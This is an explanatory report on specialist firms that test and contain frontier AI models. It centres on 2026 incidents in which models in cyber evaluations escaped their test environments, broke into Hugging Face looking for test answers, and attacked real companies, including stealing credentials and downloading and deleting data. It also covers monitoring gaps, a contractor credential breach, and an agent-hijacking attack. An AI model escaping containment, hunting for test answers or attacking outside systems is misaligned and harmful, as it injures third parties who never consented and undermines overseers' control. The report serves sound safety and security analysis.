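# Specialist security firms that test, contain and investigate AI systems for frontier developers

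## What security firms do for AI developers

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They often let outside organisations examine a model before release to find out what harm it could do. Some of these organisations are specialist security firms, businesses that mainly test or secure advanced AI models. The most prominent is Irregular, a firm of about 50 people with two Israeli founders. Non-profits, government institutes, general security companies and auditors do related work, and the term "outside assessor" covers them all.

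Developers use outside assessors to test models for dangerous abilities, contain the models during testing, and investigate when something goes wrong.

### Why developers let outsiders in

A developer needs to know what a model can do before deciding whether to release it and with which safeguards. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cyber evaluations, which measure how well a model carries out hacking tasks, as a critical step towards release, because the company designs its safeguards around the abilities it finds. A model that finds unknown flaws in real software needs much stronger protection against misuse by hackers than one that can only solve textbook exercises.

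Developers run many such tests themselves, but good tests take a long time to build and soon become too easy. Anthropic started in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, which involve breaking into a practice system to retrieve hidden data. It has kept adding harder benchmarks since. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes, warned that evaluations their designers expected to last for years now last only months before models score near the maximum. An outside firm can spread the cost of rebuilding tests over several clients. Anthropic says it uses partners because they supply environments and scenarios more diverse than it could build alone.

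Outside testing is also more credible, because a developer that tests its own model has a commercial reason to find it safe enough to sell. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments protect against "self-confirmation" and blind spots, and that it hopes they will build trust in its own results.

Outside assessors sometimes review a developer's experiment because they can't run it themselves. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download and modify, it wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make them through further training. Few organisations outside the large developers have the computing infrastructure for that experiment, so OpenAI ran it in-house and asked outside assessors to review the methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI changed the final training procedure in response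 to their comments and published its reasons for rejecting some of their recommendations.

### Testing, containment and investigation

In a cyber evaluation, the assessor gives the model a task and lets it try, usually many times. Each attempt is called a run, and the transcript is the record of what the model wrote and did. Before testing, the developer normally switches off safeguards used in the public version, because the assessor learns little about a model's ability to attack if it refuses to try. Red-teaming is a broader term for attacking a system, or using it as an attacker would, to find out what harm is possible. It includes attacks on the safeguards themselves.

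The client gets scores and a judgement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes the firm's tests of an OpenAI model from mid-2026 on three sets of tasks. The model solved all 22 medium and hard exercises with a single objective, and 7 of 11 longer scenarios, which require a complete attack. It solved 19 of 197 challenges in the hardest set, which uses current, off-the-shelf software and devices with no planted flaws.

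Irregular counts a task as solved if any run succeeds. On the longer scenarios, the model solved 64% of tasks by that measure, but its average success rate across attempts was 28%. The 64% figure is relevant to an attacker who can keep retrying, while the average better indicates whether an attacker could rely on the model.

Irregular judged GPT-5.6 Sol slightly stronger than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, but did not think it had crossed a new threshold, because GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe flaws. The firm tested the model without the cyber protections that OpenAI adds for release, so the results estimate its raw ability, not how easily a member of the public could misuse the product. Irregular had been less concerned about two OpenAI models from 2025, o3 and o4-mini, which it concluded posed no significant risk as offensive tools.

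Containment means keeping a model's actions inside the environment meant for it, and keeping outsiders away from the model. The firm supplies the evaluation environment, which consists of the computers and simulated networks in which the model works, and gives some assurance that nothing the model does there will reach a real system. It must also guard the model, since an unreleased model without its usual safeguards would be valuable to a thief. Anthropic now thinks that evaluation environments increasingly need the same security standard as any other system in which its models run, though it acknowledged in July 2026 that a practice network of invented companies can look low-risk.

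An investigation includes forensic work to establish which systems the model entered, what it took and whom it affected. It also includes analysis of the model's behaviour, such as whether the model treated the targets as real in its written reasoning. The two tasks require different skills, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI went to different organisations for them.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running an internal cyber evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, both with reduced safeguards. The models escaped a test environment that OpenAI had considered highly isolated, reached the internet, and entered Hugging Face's production systems to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and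 made it public the week before OpenAI identified the models as its own. OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike, a large cybersecurity company, to check its account of what the models had done on both companies' networks. It brought in two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the models' behaviour.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs. On 30 July it reported that its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests at Irregular, where a misconfiguration had left the environment open to the internet. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) reported an incident of its own at Irregular and a separate one at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which had deliberately allowed internet access. Meta confirmed a case at Irregular the same week (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google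 was last, disclosing in mid-September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Irregular then confirmed that the four developers' cases were one issue. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) places them all in May, but Anthropic dates its earliest incidents to April.

### Five kinds of outside assessor

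The organisations that do this work differ most in where their money comes from.

| Kind | Examples | Typical work for frontier developers | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist security firms | Irregular, Crystal Peak Security | Cyber evaluations, evaluation environments, advice on protecting models | Client fees; venture capital in Irregular's case |
| General security firms | CrowdStrike | Investigating intrusions | Product sales and fees from companies of every sort |
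| Non-profits | METR, Redwood Research, Apollo Research | Tests for autonomy and deception, reviews of model behaviour | Mainly grants and donations |
| Government institutes | UK AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests bearing on national security, attacks on safeguards | Taxes |
| Assurance firms | Schellman, A-LIGN | Audits of a company's procedures against published standards | Fees from the company under audit |

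The first row has fewer firms than the investment in AI security would suggest. Crystal Peak Security worked with Irregular and UK AISI on the institute's advanced hacking tasks, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Axios reported in July 2026 that Wiz, a cloud security company, and Vals AI, which builds benchmarks, have been developing tests similar to Irregular's. Much of the investment goes to firms that serve customers other than frontier developers. HiddenLayer raised $100 million in September 2026 to expand its enterprise platform, according to *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* (Arghire, 2026). Straiker raised $64 million in June to test and protect the AI agents that businesses use, according to *Straiker raises $64M to secure enterprise AI agents* (Dina, 2026). Protecting companies that have bought AI products is different work from measuring unreleased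 models, so neither firm's fundraising is evidence that frontier developers have more suppliers to choose from.

Some non-profits are paid for their assessments. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment in cash or in credits for using its models, though some decline it on principle. Payment never depends on the results, which removes the most direct incentive to please the client, but assessors who hope for another contract still have one.

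Government institutes have no such contract to lose, though they do depend on the developer for access. Both UK AISI and CAISI work with OpenAI under voluntary agreements. In July 2025 CAISI found two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and built an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI sent the company more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, after OpenAI had given it prototypes and internal policy guidance that no real attacker would have. UK AISI does this work both to inform governments about AI's risks and to help developers fix their systems, according to its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

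Assurance firms such as Schellman and A-LIGN work least directly with the models. They check whether a company follows the procedures in a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI management, and certify it if it does. A developer can pass such an audit without the auditor learning how well its newest model can hack.

### Irregular

Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular in 2023 under the name Pattern Labs. According to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026), they met at debating championships; Lahav had worked in AI research at IBM and Nevo in Google's research department. Irregular wrote in March 2025 that several frontier developers were using its testing platform. In September 2025 it announced $80 million in funding. SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025) lists the venture capital firms Sequoia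 and Redpoint as lead investors and the chief executive of Wiz among the individual investors. CNBC put the firm's value at $450 million. Irregular's profile, *Introducing Frontier AI Security*, reported "millions in annual revenue", so its funding far exceeded its annual revenue at that stage.

Irregular's clients include all four developers whose models broke out of its tests. Nevo told Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, in September 2026 that Google and OpenAI "have become our clients" (*Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm*, 2026). The Information, a technology news outlet, had already reported when the firm was two years old that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had hired it to work out how people might misuse their models for cyberattacks or fraud.

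System cards, the documents that developers publish with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards, are the best public record of this work. OpenAI's cards for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 cite Irregular's evaluations, and the GPT-5 card gives them four pages. Irregular's *A Frontier Fortnight* adds GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and several Anthropic models, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, to this list. Irregular also provides SOLVE, a scoring system for tasks in finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic used it for Claude Opus 4.5, and the UK government uses it as well.

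The firm has also worked on protecting models from theft. It co-wrote a paper with RAND, an American research organisation, on securing model weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to copy a model. It also published a white paper with Anthropic on confidential inference, which means running a model using confidential computing. Confidential computing uses special hardware to shield data while a processor works on it, so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. According to Irregular, the two companies set out design principles for running a model this way, which would protect both the weights and users' data.

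### When a supplier becomes infrastructure

A security firm becomes infrastructure when a developer cannot release on schedule without it, and Irregular comes close because its testing happens so near to release. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular says that it typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a deployment, on the model due for release and at least one other for comparison, and usually finishes in 48 to 72 hours. A developer that allows three days for this work has no time to hire a replacement if the firm drops out. Irregular could also compare GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 because it had run both on the same tasks, whereas a new firm with new tasks would have to test the earlier models again to make such comparisons.

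Globes wrote that without Irregular's environment, developers would need hundreds of security staff to do the testing manually. The newspaper gives no source for the figure, so it should be treated as a rough impression.

However, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes an Irregular score as a condition of release. OpenAI says outside evaluations supplement those it carries out under its Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities. After the incidents of 2026, Anthropic paused all outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models but halted its internal ones only briefly, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. A developer with its own evaluations can therefore still test its models while outside testing is paused.

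Nevo says that no client left and that relations with them grew closer. He has an interest in saying so, but investors seem to have drawn a similar conclusion. Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reported on 23 September that the firm was raising money at more than three times its valuation a year earlier, though the round was not yet final. The largest developers could probably release a model without Irregular, but they would have less outside evidence to support the decision. A developer with a small security team would find that much harder. Developers that turned to a government institute instead would not avoid Irregular's work entirely, since the firm helped build the hardest of UK AISI's hacking tasks.

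## Testing a model compared with a penetration test

Companies hired security firms to carry out penetration tests long before frontier developers wanted their models tested. In a penetration test, the firm attacks the client's systems, with permission and within an agreed scope, to find weaknesses. Cyber evaluations use many of the same techniques, but the client's model does the attacking and the firm provides the targets. Several of the usual protections in a penetration test depend on the firm being the attacker and the client being the target.

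### A penetration test, step by step

Two guides describe penetration testing in detail. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides a test into four phases: planning, discovery, attack and reporting. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), a manual by experienced testers, has seven phases, mainly because it splits discovery and attack more finely.

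Most of the legal protection comes from planning. Under PTES's *Pre-engagement Interactions*, testing begins only after the client signs a Permission to Test, which sets out the scope, warns that testing can make systems unstable, and releases the testers from liability if something crashes. Scarfone and colleagues recommend involving lawyers in any intrusive test.

The scope defines what the testers may attack, usually as a list of network addresses. A second list names systems they must leave alone, such as a payroll database that the client can't risk losing. Testers should check that the client owns every target, because an address on the list could belong to a hospital or a government agency. A client can't give permission on behalf of the cloud company that hosts its systems, so the testers need that company's consent too.

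The rules of engagement define how the test will run, including working hours, permitted tools, the handling of sensitive data and the conditions for halting. They also authorise acts that the client's policies normally forbid. PTES adds an emergency contact list with two technical contacts at the client and two at each target organisation, all reachable at any hour.

The testers then gather information about the target, scan it and look for known weaknesses. In the attack phase, they try to exploit these weaknesses to confirm that they are real. A successful attack often gives only limited access, so the testers return to discovery from their new position and look for a way further in. The client can require them to stop before a step that would cause damage.

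Testers record each action with its time, tool, command and source address. The log lets the client distinguish the test from a real intrusion, and it protects the testers if someone blames them for a fault. When testers reach sensitive data, they should prove it without taking the data, for example with a screenshot of the database's structure.

The final report describes each weakness, rates its risk and recommends a fix. After the client makes the fixes, the testers can retest them. Scarfone and colleagues note that only an exact repeat of the original test can verify a fix.

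### A cyber evaluation, step by step

A cyber evaluation starts with choosing a threat to simulate. Irregular says that it and its clients had both identified a malicious employee with an AI model as a serious risk. The scenario behind the best-known of its 2026 incidents therefore tested whether a model could help such an employee at a medium-sized company access sensitive data in a production database.

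Engineers then invent a company, simulate its network and base the task on real attacks. In this case the model had to survey the company's systems, find and use private keys, study the target, extract data and try to avoid detection. Its instructions gave it the target's name and addresses in the simulated network. Irregular sometimes also allows controlled internet access, on the grounds that real attackers use the internet and a scenario without it can be unrealistic.

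The developer then decides which safeguards to remove. In the runs where Claude reached real systems, Anthropic had switched off the automated filters and monitoring that normally block misuse, but the models kept their safety training. Anthropic sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training too.

The firm runs each scenario many times, often with different settings, because a model may fail at a task on one attempt and succeed on the next. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a task on each independent run, its chance of succeeding at least once in *n* runs is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 18% for 10 runs and 87% for 100. A firm that stopped after 10 runs would probably report that the model couldn't do the task.

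The firm also runs at least one other model on the same scenarios as a baseline, because a score depends on how hard the tasks are and means little alone. If the new model does much better than the baseline under the same conditions, the difference probably comes from the model.

The results then go to the developer. No fix and retest need follow, and the next test is usually of the next model.

### The attacker and the target change places

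In a penetration test, the firm attacks the client's systems, whereas a cyber evaluation tests the client's model by having it attack the firm's systems. The table compares these two services with a third, red-teaming a developer's safeguards or products.

| | Penetration test | Cyber evaluation | Red-teaming safeguards or products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The firm's staff | The client's model | The assessor's staff, often with automated tools |
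| Intended target | The client's systems | A simulated network that the firm built | The developer's product or its protections |
| Who can permit the attack | The client, plus any outside owners | The firm | The developer |
| Main result | Weaknesses to fix | An estimate of ability | Weaknesses to fix |

The firm running a cyber evaluation owns the practice network and can authorise attacks on it, so nobody has to establish who owns the targets. The developer and the firm still need to agree in writing on what the model can reach. Anthropic attributes the open internet connection in its incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Irregular now plans a clearer process for documenting each test's set-up and assumptions with its clients, which would serve some of the same purpose as a penetration test's rules of engagement.

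Scope is harder to enforce on a model than on a person. The firm can limit what the model can reach and use the prompt to specify what it may touch. Anthropic's prompt did not limit where Claude could look for the hidden data, and Anthropic thinks clear limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet. In UK AISI's case, nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do on the internet, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

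Clearer prompts would be an easy improvement, but they can't replace technical barriers. Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Human testers also work under written instructions, often with nothing physically stopping them from going further. However, they can be prosecuted if they do, and PTES warns that they are personally accountable for any law they break. A model faces no such penalty, so the network has to do more to contain it.

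A phone call can be enough to stop a penetration test. Scarfone and colleagues recommend that testers pause when an incident occurs and resume only with approval. In a model evaluation, someone must first notice that the model is acting outside the exercise. Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April 2026, but it saw the first signs of a problem only on 23 July. It stopped its cyber evaluations that day and identified the incidents the next. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had detected the activity. UK AISI noticed its own incident through unusual data transfers. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists real-time monitoring among the changes AISI made before resuming most of its work in the autumn.

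The model might also stop by itself. In one of Anthropic's three incidents, an internal research model concluded that its target was real and ended the attack, but it had already broken into a company's application, so its judgement came too late to serve as a stop condition. Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, but carried on each time. Anthropic cautions against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

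Penetration tests and model evaluations differ most in who they put at risk. A penetration test can crash a client's systems or expose its data, but the client accepted that risk and benefits from the results. A model evaluation runs on a disposable practice network, so it should harm nobody if the model stays inside. If the model gets out, any harm falls on people who never agreed to take part.

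OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms, for example, that the models targeted Hugging Face without anyone instructing them to. At UK AISI, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

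In another of Anthropic's incidents, a model published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. One belonged to a security company the model had no information about. A list of forbidden targets could not have protected that company, because nobody could have known to include it. An evaluation therefore needs a list of permitted targets, with everything else blocked.

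### Red-teaming a developer's safeguards and products

A developer can also ask outsiders to attack the protections around its model. This is much closer to a penetration test, because the outsiders attack something the developer owns, and the developer can fix the flaws they find.

Penetration testers look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any one alone, and CAISI, the US government institute, did the same with ChatGPT Agent. It found two flaws that it at first thought were useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. It then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, in which hidden instructions take control of an AI agent. The combination could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

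UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards included retesting. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. The two met roughly weekly from May to August 2025. OpenAI fixed some problems in the product's engineering and policy enforcement, and retrained some of the classifiers that detect misuse. By the end, developing an attack that worked across the whole system required sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings. OpenAI expects that its monitoring would probably catch a real attacker at that stage and lead to a ban.

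OpenAI gave the institute prototypes, policy guidance and access to the written reasoning of its monitoring models, and it also suspended account bans. Penetration testers often get similar inside information because it lets them find more in the time available. But a successful attack under these conditions shows only that a weakness exists, not how easily an outsider would find it.

A fix can be harder to confirm in an AI model than in conventional software. CAISI's attack worked about half the time, so a single failed attempt after the fix would have been weak evidence that the fix had worked. Some weaknesses also can't be fixed with a simple patch. Government testers found a bypass of Claude's safeguards so severe that Anthropic restructured the whole safeguard system, according to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*.

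### What a finding means

A good penetration-test finding is reproducible. The report shows how the testers got in, and the client can repeat the same steps, which should fail once the flaw is fixed.

A successful evaluation run shows that a model can do at least what it did in that run. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes this as a lower bound on the model's capabilities. It is less clear how well the ability carries over to a different setting. A model that breaks into one simulated company may struggle against another with different software and active defenders.

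A model's failure at a task is harder to interpret than its success, because the model may lack the ability or the firm may have given it too few attempts, poor tools or a faulty environment. Penetration tests have a similar problem, since testers work to a deadline that real attackers don't have. A report that finds no problems can therefore be falsely reassuring in either service. Developers use model evaluations to choose safeguards, so a developer that underestimates its model may release it with too few.

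A score can also be too high. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. If they had found and used the answers, their score would have been a poor measure of their ability to solve the tasks as intended. The assessor needs to read the transcript to know which ability a success demonstrates.

Most importantly, a developer can't patch an ability the way a client patches a flaw. The skill that lets a model break into a network may also help a defender secure one, so the developer may want to keep it and restrict who can use it. The developer then decides how to control access and monitor use, and red-teaming tests whether those protections work.

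### The limits of a signed letter

The rules of penetration testing can fail when the client lacks the authority it appears to have. In the best-known example, Iowa's state court administration hired the security firm Coalfire to test its buildings and computer systems.

Shortly after midnight on 11 September 2019, two Coalfire employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, entered the Dallas County Courthouse and set off an alarm. They waited for the police, as their procedure required. Their contract let them impersonate staff, follow employees through doors and enter restricted areas, but not force doors open or interfere with alarms. KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020) reports that they showed the deputies a letter that described the job and listed phone numbers for state employees who could confirm it. The deputies called some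 of those employees and seemed satisfied.

Then the county sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived. The testers had used a tool to open a door, which he regarded as forcing it. He also said they had tried to turn off the alarm, which Coalfire denied. One contact on the letter had not answered the phone, and another did not think the men had permission for physical break-ins. According to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026), Leonard insisted that he controlled the courthouse and that only he could authorise such work.

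The two men spent nearly 24 hours in jail on a felony burglary charge. Prosecutors later reduced the charges to trespass and dropped them on 30 January 2020. The men sued, and on 21 January 2026 the county and Leonard agreed to pay them $600,000, as their lawyer confirmed (Diaz, 2026, *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*). The settlement ended the lawsuit without a ruling on who had the right to authorise the test.

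A law firm that investigated for the state courts found no ill intent, but it did find ambiguous contract language and a misunderstanding over whether the testers could enter outside business hours. Associated Press (2019) reported that the courts appeared to have authority over security in their own areas, such as courtrooms and judges' chambers, but that it was unclear whether this extended to the rest of the building. Iowa's Supreme Court then banned physical break-ins by testers and required a lawyer to review every testing contract.

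Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, told KrebsOnSecurity that the firm had not known that the state and the county each owned some of the things in the courthouse. He added that the industry had no standard for such legal problems. That is only partly true, because NIST's 2008 guide advised testers to obtain written consent from outside owners, though it dealt mainly with computer networks. Chris Nickerson, who runs another security consultancy, said testing firms were responsible for asking inexperienced clients whether every relevant authority had agreed.

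The courts had also wanted the test kept secret from local police to make it realistic. The secrecy made the test more informative, but it meant the sheriff learned about the test from an alarm. Giving a model internet access during a cyber evaluation creates a similar trade-off, except that the people who aren't told may also be the ones whose systems the model attacks.

### Who could authorise a model to leave the exercise

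By the same reasoning, only someone with authority over an outside system can permit a model to attack it. A developer can decide how its model is used, and a testing firm can let the model attack the firm's own network, but neither can authorise access to another company's servers. Describing everything as a simulation in the prompt doesn't change this. Coalfire's client had at least some authority over parts of the courthouse, whereas Anthropic and Irregular had none over the systems of the three organisations that Claude entered.

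A firm could lawfully test a model on a real system by following ordinary penetration-testing practice. A company could volunteer its system as a target, sign a permission to test, obtain its hosting provider's consent and keep someone on call to stop the run. This would be a penetration test with a model as the tester, and a person at the firm would have to take responsibility for the model's conduct. It is unsettled how far that responsibility would extend if the model went beyond what the permission covered. Martin reported in August 2026 that significant questions about legal liability remained unanswered.

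This approach works only for targets chosen in advance. The operator of a public software registry could agree to host a harmful package for a test but could not consent for everyone who might download it, so the test would need a private copy of the registry. Scarfone and colleagues warn that test systems usually differ from the real ones and that testers can miss weaknesses as a result. Similarly, an AI developer that tests its model on a copy gets a less reliable estimate of what the model could do on the real internet.

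## Keeping a model contained in a contractor's test environment

A developer and a testing firm cannot authorise a model to attack an outside company, so the firm has to keep the model from reaching outside companies' systems. Containment also means keeping outsiders away from the model.

Both are harder when a contractor runs the environment. The developer knows the model and decides which safeguards to remove, while the contractor knows how its network connects to the outside world. Each can assume the other has checked something that neither has. Containment failed in both directions in 2026. The best-documented failures involved borrowed credentials and open connections rather than sophisticated attacks on strong barriers.

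### Keeping outsiders away from the model

A firm can test a model without having its own copy. The model stays on the developer's computers, and the firm sends it requests through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. A secret key identifies the firm, so anyone who obtains the key, or an employee's login, may be able to use the model.

In April 2026, outsiders reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor. The model is unusually good at finding software flaws, so Anthropic had given it only to selected organisations, to let defenders prepare before attackers had anything similar. *Security Leaders Discuss the Claude Mythos Breach* (Alger, 2026) collects comments that security executives made while Anthropic was still investigating. Agnidipta Sarkar of ColorTokens said that a member of an online group interested in unreleased models used the credentials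 of a contractor's employee. The group reportedly guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses. Sarkar said that Anthropic detected the breach and contained it to that contractor's environment.

These accounts are second-hand, and most of the executives work for companies that sell security products. But they broadly agree that the weak point was a contractor's access, not Anthropic's core systems. Heath Renfrow of Fenix24 dismissed the group's reported claim that it meant no harm, arguing that unauthorised access is a loss of control whatever the motive. That seems right for a model whose developer relies on restricted access to prevent misuse.

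None of the executives identified the contractor as a testing firm, but testing firms hold the same kind of access, sometimes to models with fewer protections. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, ran workshops on the risks of giving outside evaluators access to closed models and developed a matrix of access types and risks. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to keep API keys outside the test environment, which also stops a model searching there for credentials from finding the key used to access it.

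### The open connection at Irregular

The tests in which Claude broke into three organisations should have run in a sealed environment. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines had a live connection. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew of the fault until July, and Irregular says that internet access was "unintentionally made available". Anthropic blames a misunderstanding, but neither company's account explains it, so it is hard to tell which company should have caught the mistake.

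The prompt's false statement that no real website was within reach made the open connection more dangerous, because it gave the model a reason to treat a real website it came across as part of the exercise. Practice networks often contain realistic details, so the site's realistic appearance did not show that it was outside the exercise.

The most serious harm occurred because a company that Irregular invented for its scenario about a malicious employee had a name matching a real domain. The firm normally checks invented names against real companies and websites, but this time the check missed the domain, which was little known. The models still stayed inside the simulated network in the vast majority of runs.

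In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In its September reassessment, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Irregular says the site was easy for most frontier models to exploit because it lacked several common security practices.

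The prompts set no search limits, which mattered in the other two incidents, neither of which involved a name clash. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on a public software registry after making a great effort to open an account there. An internal research model couldn't reach its intended target, so it scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application.

Nobody was watching for this as it happened. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Each affected run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person alerted within an hour could have stopped most of them early.

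Irregular argues that such monitoring is difficult because a hacking test is full of actions that look like an attack, and existing tools flag most of them, including the ones the model is supposed to take. The incidents also tended to begin late in a run, often after hundreds of steps. These problems make it hard to judge a model's behaviour from its transcript, but they matter less for network traffic. If an environment is supposed to have no internet connection, any contact with an outside address is a fault, whatever the model is doing. Anthropic accepts that it and Irregular could have checked the connections before testing and reviewed the network logs more thoroughly.

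### The fourth incident

In its first search, Anthropic used AI agents to look through the 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It had left out some other runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the transcripts of those runs in August while assembling material for METR's review, and they contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally caused an address conflict on the practice network, which cut off its target and made the task impossible. The model tried to abort the task, but another configuration fault stopped the abort command from working. It tried to give up seven more times, then explored its surroundings, found the open connection, entered a third party's machine and read one person's personal information. The run ended only when the model reached its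 token limit.

A working stop command would probably have prevented this incident. The January date also means an open connection went unnoticed for about six months, two or three months longer than Anthropic's July account suggested.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. An automated first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic says the search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity, which does not rule out milder ones. The total is now seven runs by four models, all in evaluations built by the same partner.

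### What OpenAI, Meta and Google reported

OpenAI learned of its own case from Irregular on 29 July and describes an incident much like Anthropic's most serious one. The models had been told they had no internet access, and the fictional target had the same name as a real domain. A model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, and also found credentials and used them to operate the site. As of early August, Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data.

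Meta's model "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service", the company said in a statement quoted in Shepparton News' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing*. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, which told Reuters that the fault was the same one Anthropic had disclosed. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported, from an unnamed source, that it had changed the hacked company's internal systems.

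Google's Gemini entered the protected systems of three companies in May. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the model used public information and guessed login details, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). In one run it tried passwords until one worked, and in two others it found credentials in public repositories. Google says the model stopped each time once it determined that the system belonged to a real company, and that the companies suffered no damage.

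### One scenario or several

Irregular says the issue came from a single evaluation scenario and that every later disclosure concerns the issue Anthropic first reported. Anthropic says its three incidents each involved a different scenario.

The two statements are consistent only if "issue" means the open internet connection, which all the cases had in common. The clashing name explains the four Opus 4.7 runs and OpenAI's case, but not the software package, the scan of 9,000 targets or the January incident. The three companies in Google's case are also hard to explain by one clashing name, even with the single detour to a similarly named site that Irregular describes.

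The difference affects the remedy. If one scenario was at fault, withdrawing it and checking names more carefully would solve most of the problem. If several scenarios ran with an open connection, the fault was in how the firm set up or checked its networks, and any scenario might have been affected. Anthropic's account is more detailed and points to the second explanation. Irregular's post partly supports that explanation, since the firm attributes most of the problems it found to "internet access controls".

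### How likely such an event is

Six affected runs in 141,006 is one in 23,501, but even events this rare become likely over the many runs that evaluations involve. If each run carries the same independent risk, the chance of at least one such event in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − 1/23,501)ⁿ, or about 19% for 5,000 runs and 57% for 20,000. A firm that runs thousands of simulations before each release could reach 20,000 within a few releases.

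Irregular says its own rate is below one in 10,000 advanced simulations. At exactly one in 10,000, the chance of at least one occurrence would be 39% in 5,000 runs and 86% in 20,000.

The rate in the faulty environment must have been higher than one in 23,501. Anthropic's 141,006 runs were those in which it thought internet access was possible. Some of them took place in a properly sealed environment, so they increased the total but couldn't have produced an incident. Anthropic hasn't said how many runs used the faulty environment, so the last column of the table assumes a tenth, purely for illustration.

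| Number of runs | Anthropic's first count (1 in 23,501) | Irregular's upper limit (1 in 10,000) | If a tenth of the runs used the faulty set-up (1 in 2,350) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | 10% | 35% |
| 5,000 | 19% | 39% | 88% |
| 20,000 | 57% | 86% | over 99% |

Even these figures are calculated as if risk were spread evenly, but four of the six runs attacked the same company in the same scenario. A developer using that scenario faced a much higher risk than one using a scenario with no name clash and a working target.

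The fourth incident's transcript came from outside the original group, so the rate doesn't simply become seven in 141,006. Dividing seven by 481 million would be worse. The resulting rate, about one in 69 million, would be that low only because the wider search included vast numbers of transcripts that had nothing to do with hacking.

### UK AISI allowed internet access on purpose

The July 2026 incident at UK AISI arose from deliberate choices. The institute gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to a real attacker's. It also arranged for the developers' filters against hacking to be switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes both choices as common practice in frontier AI evaluations.

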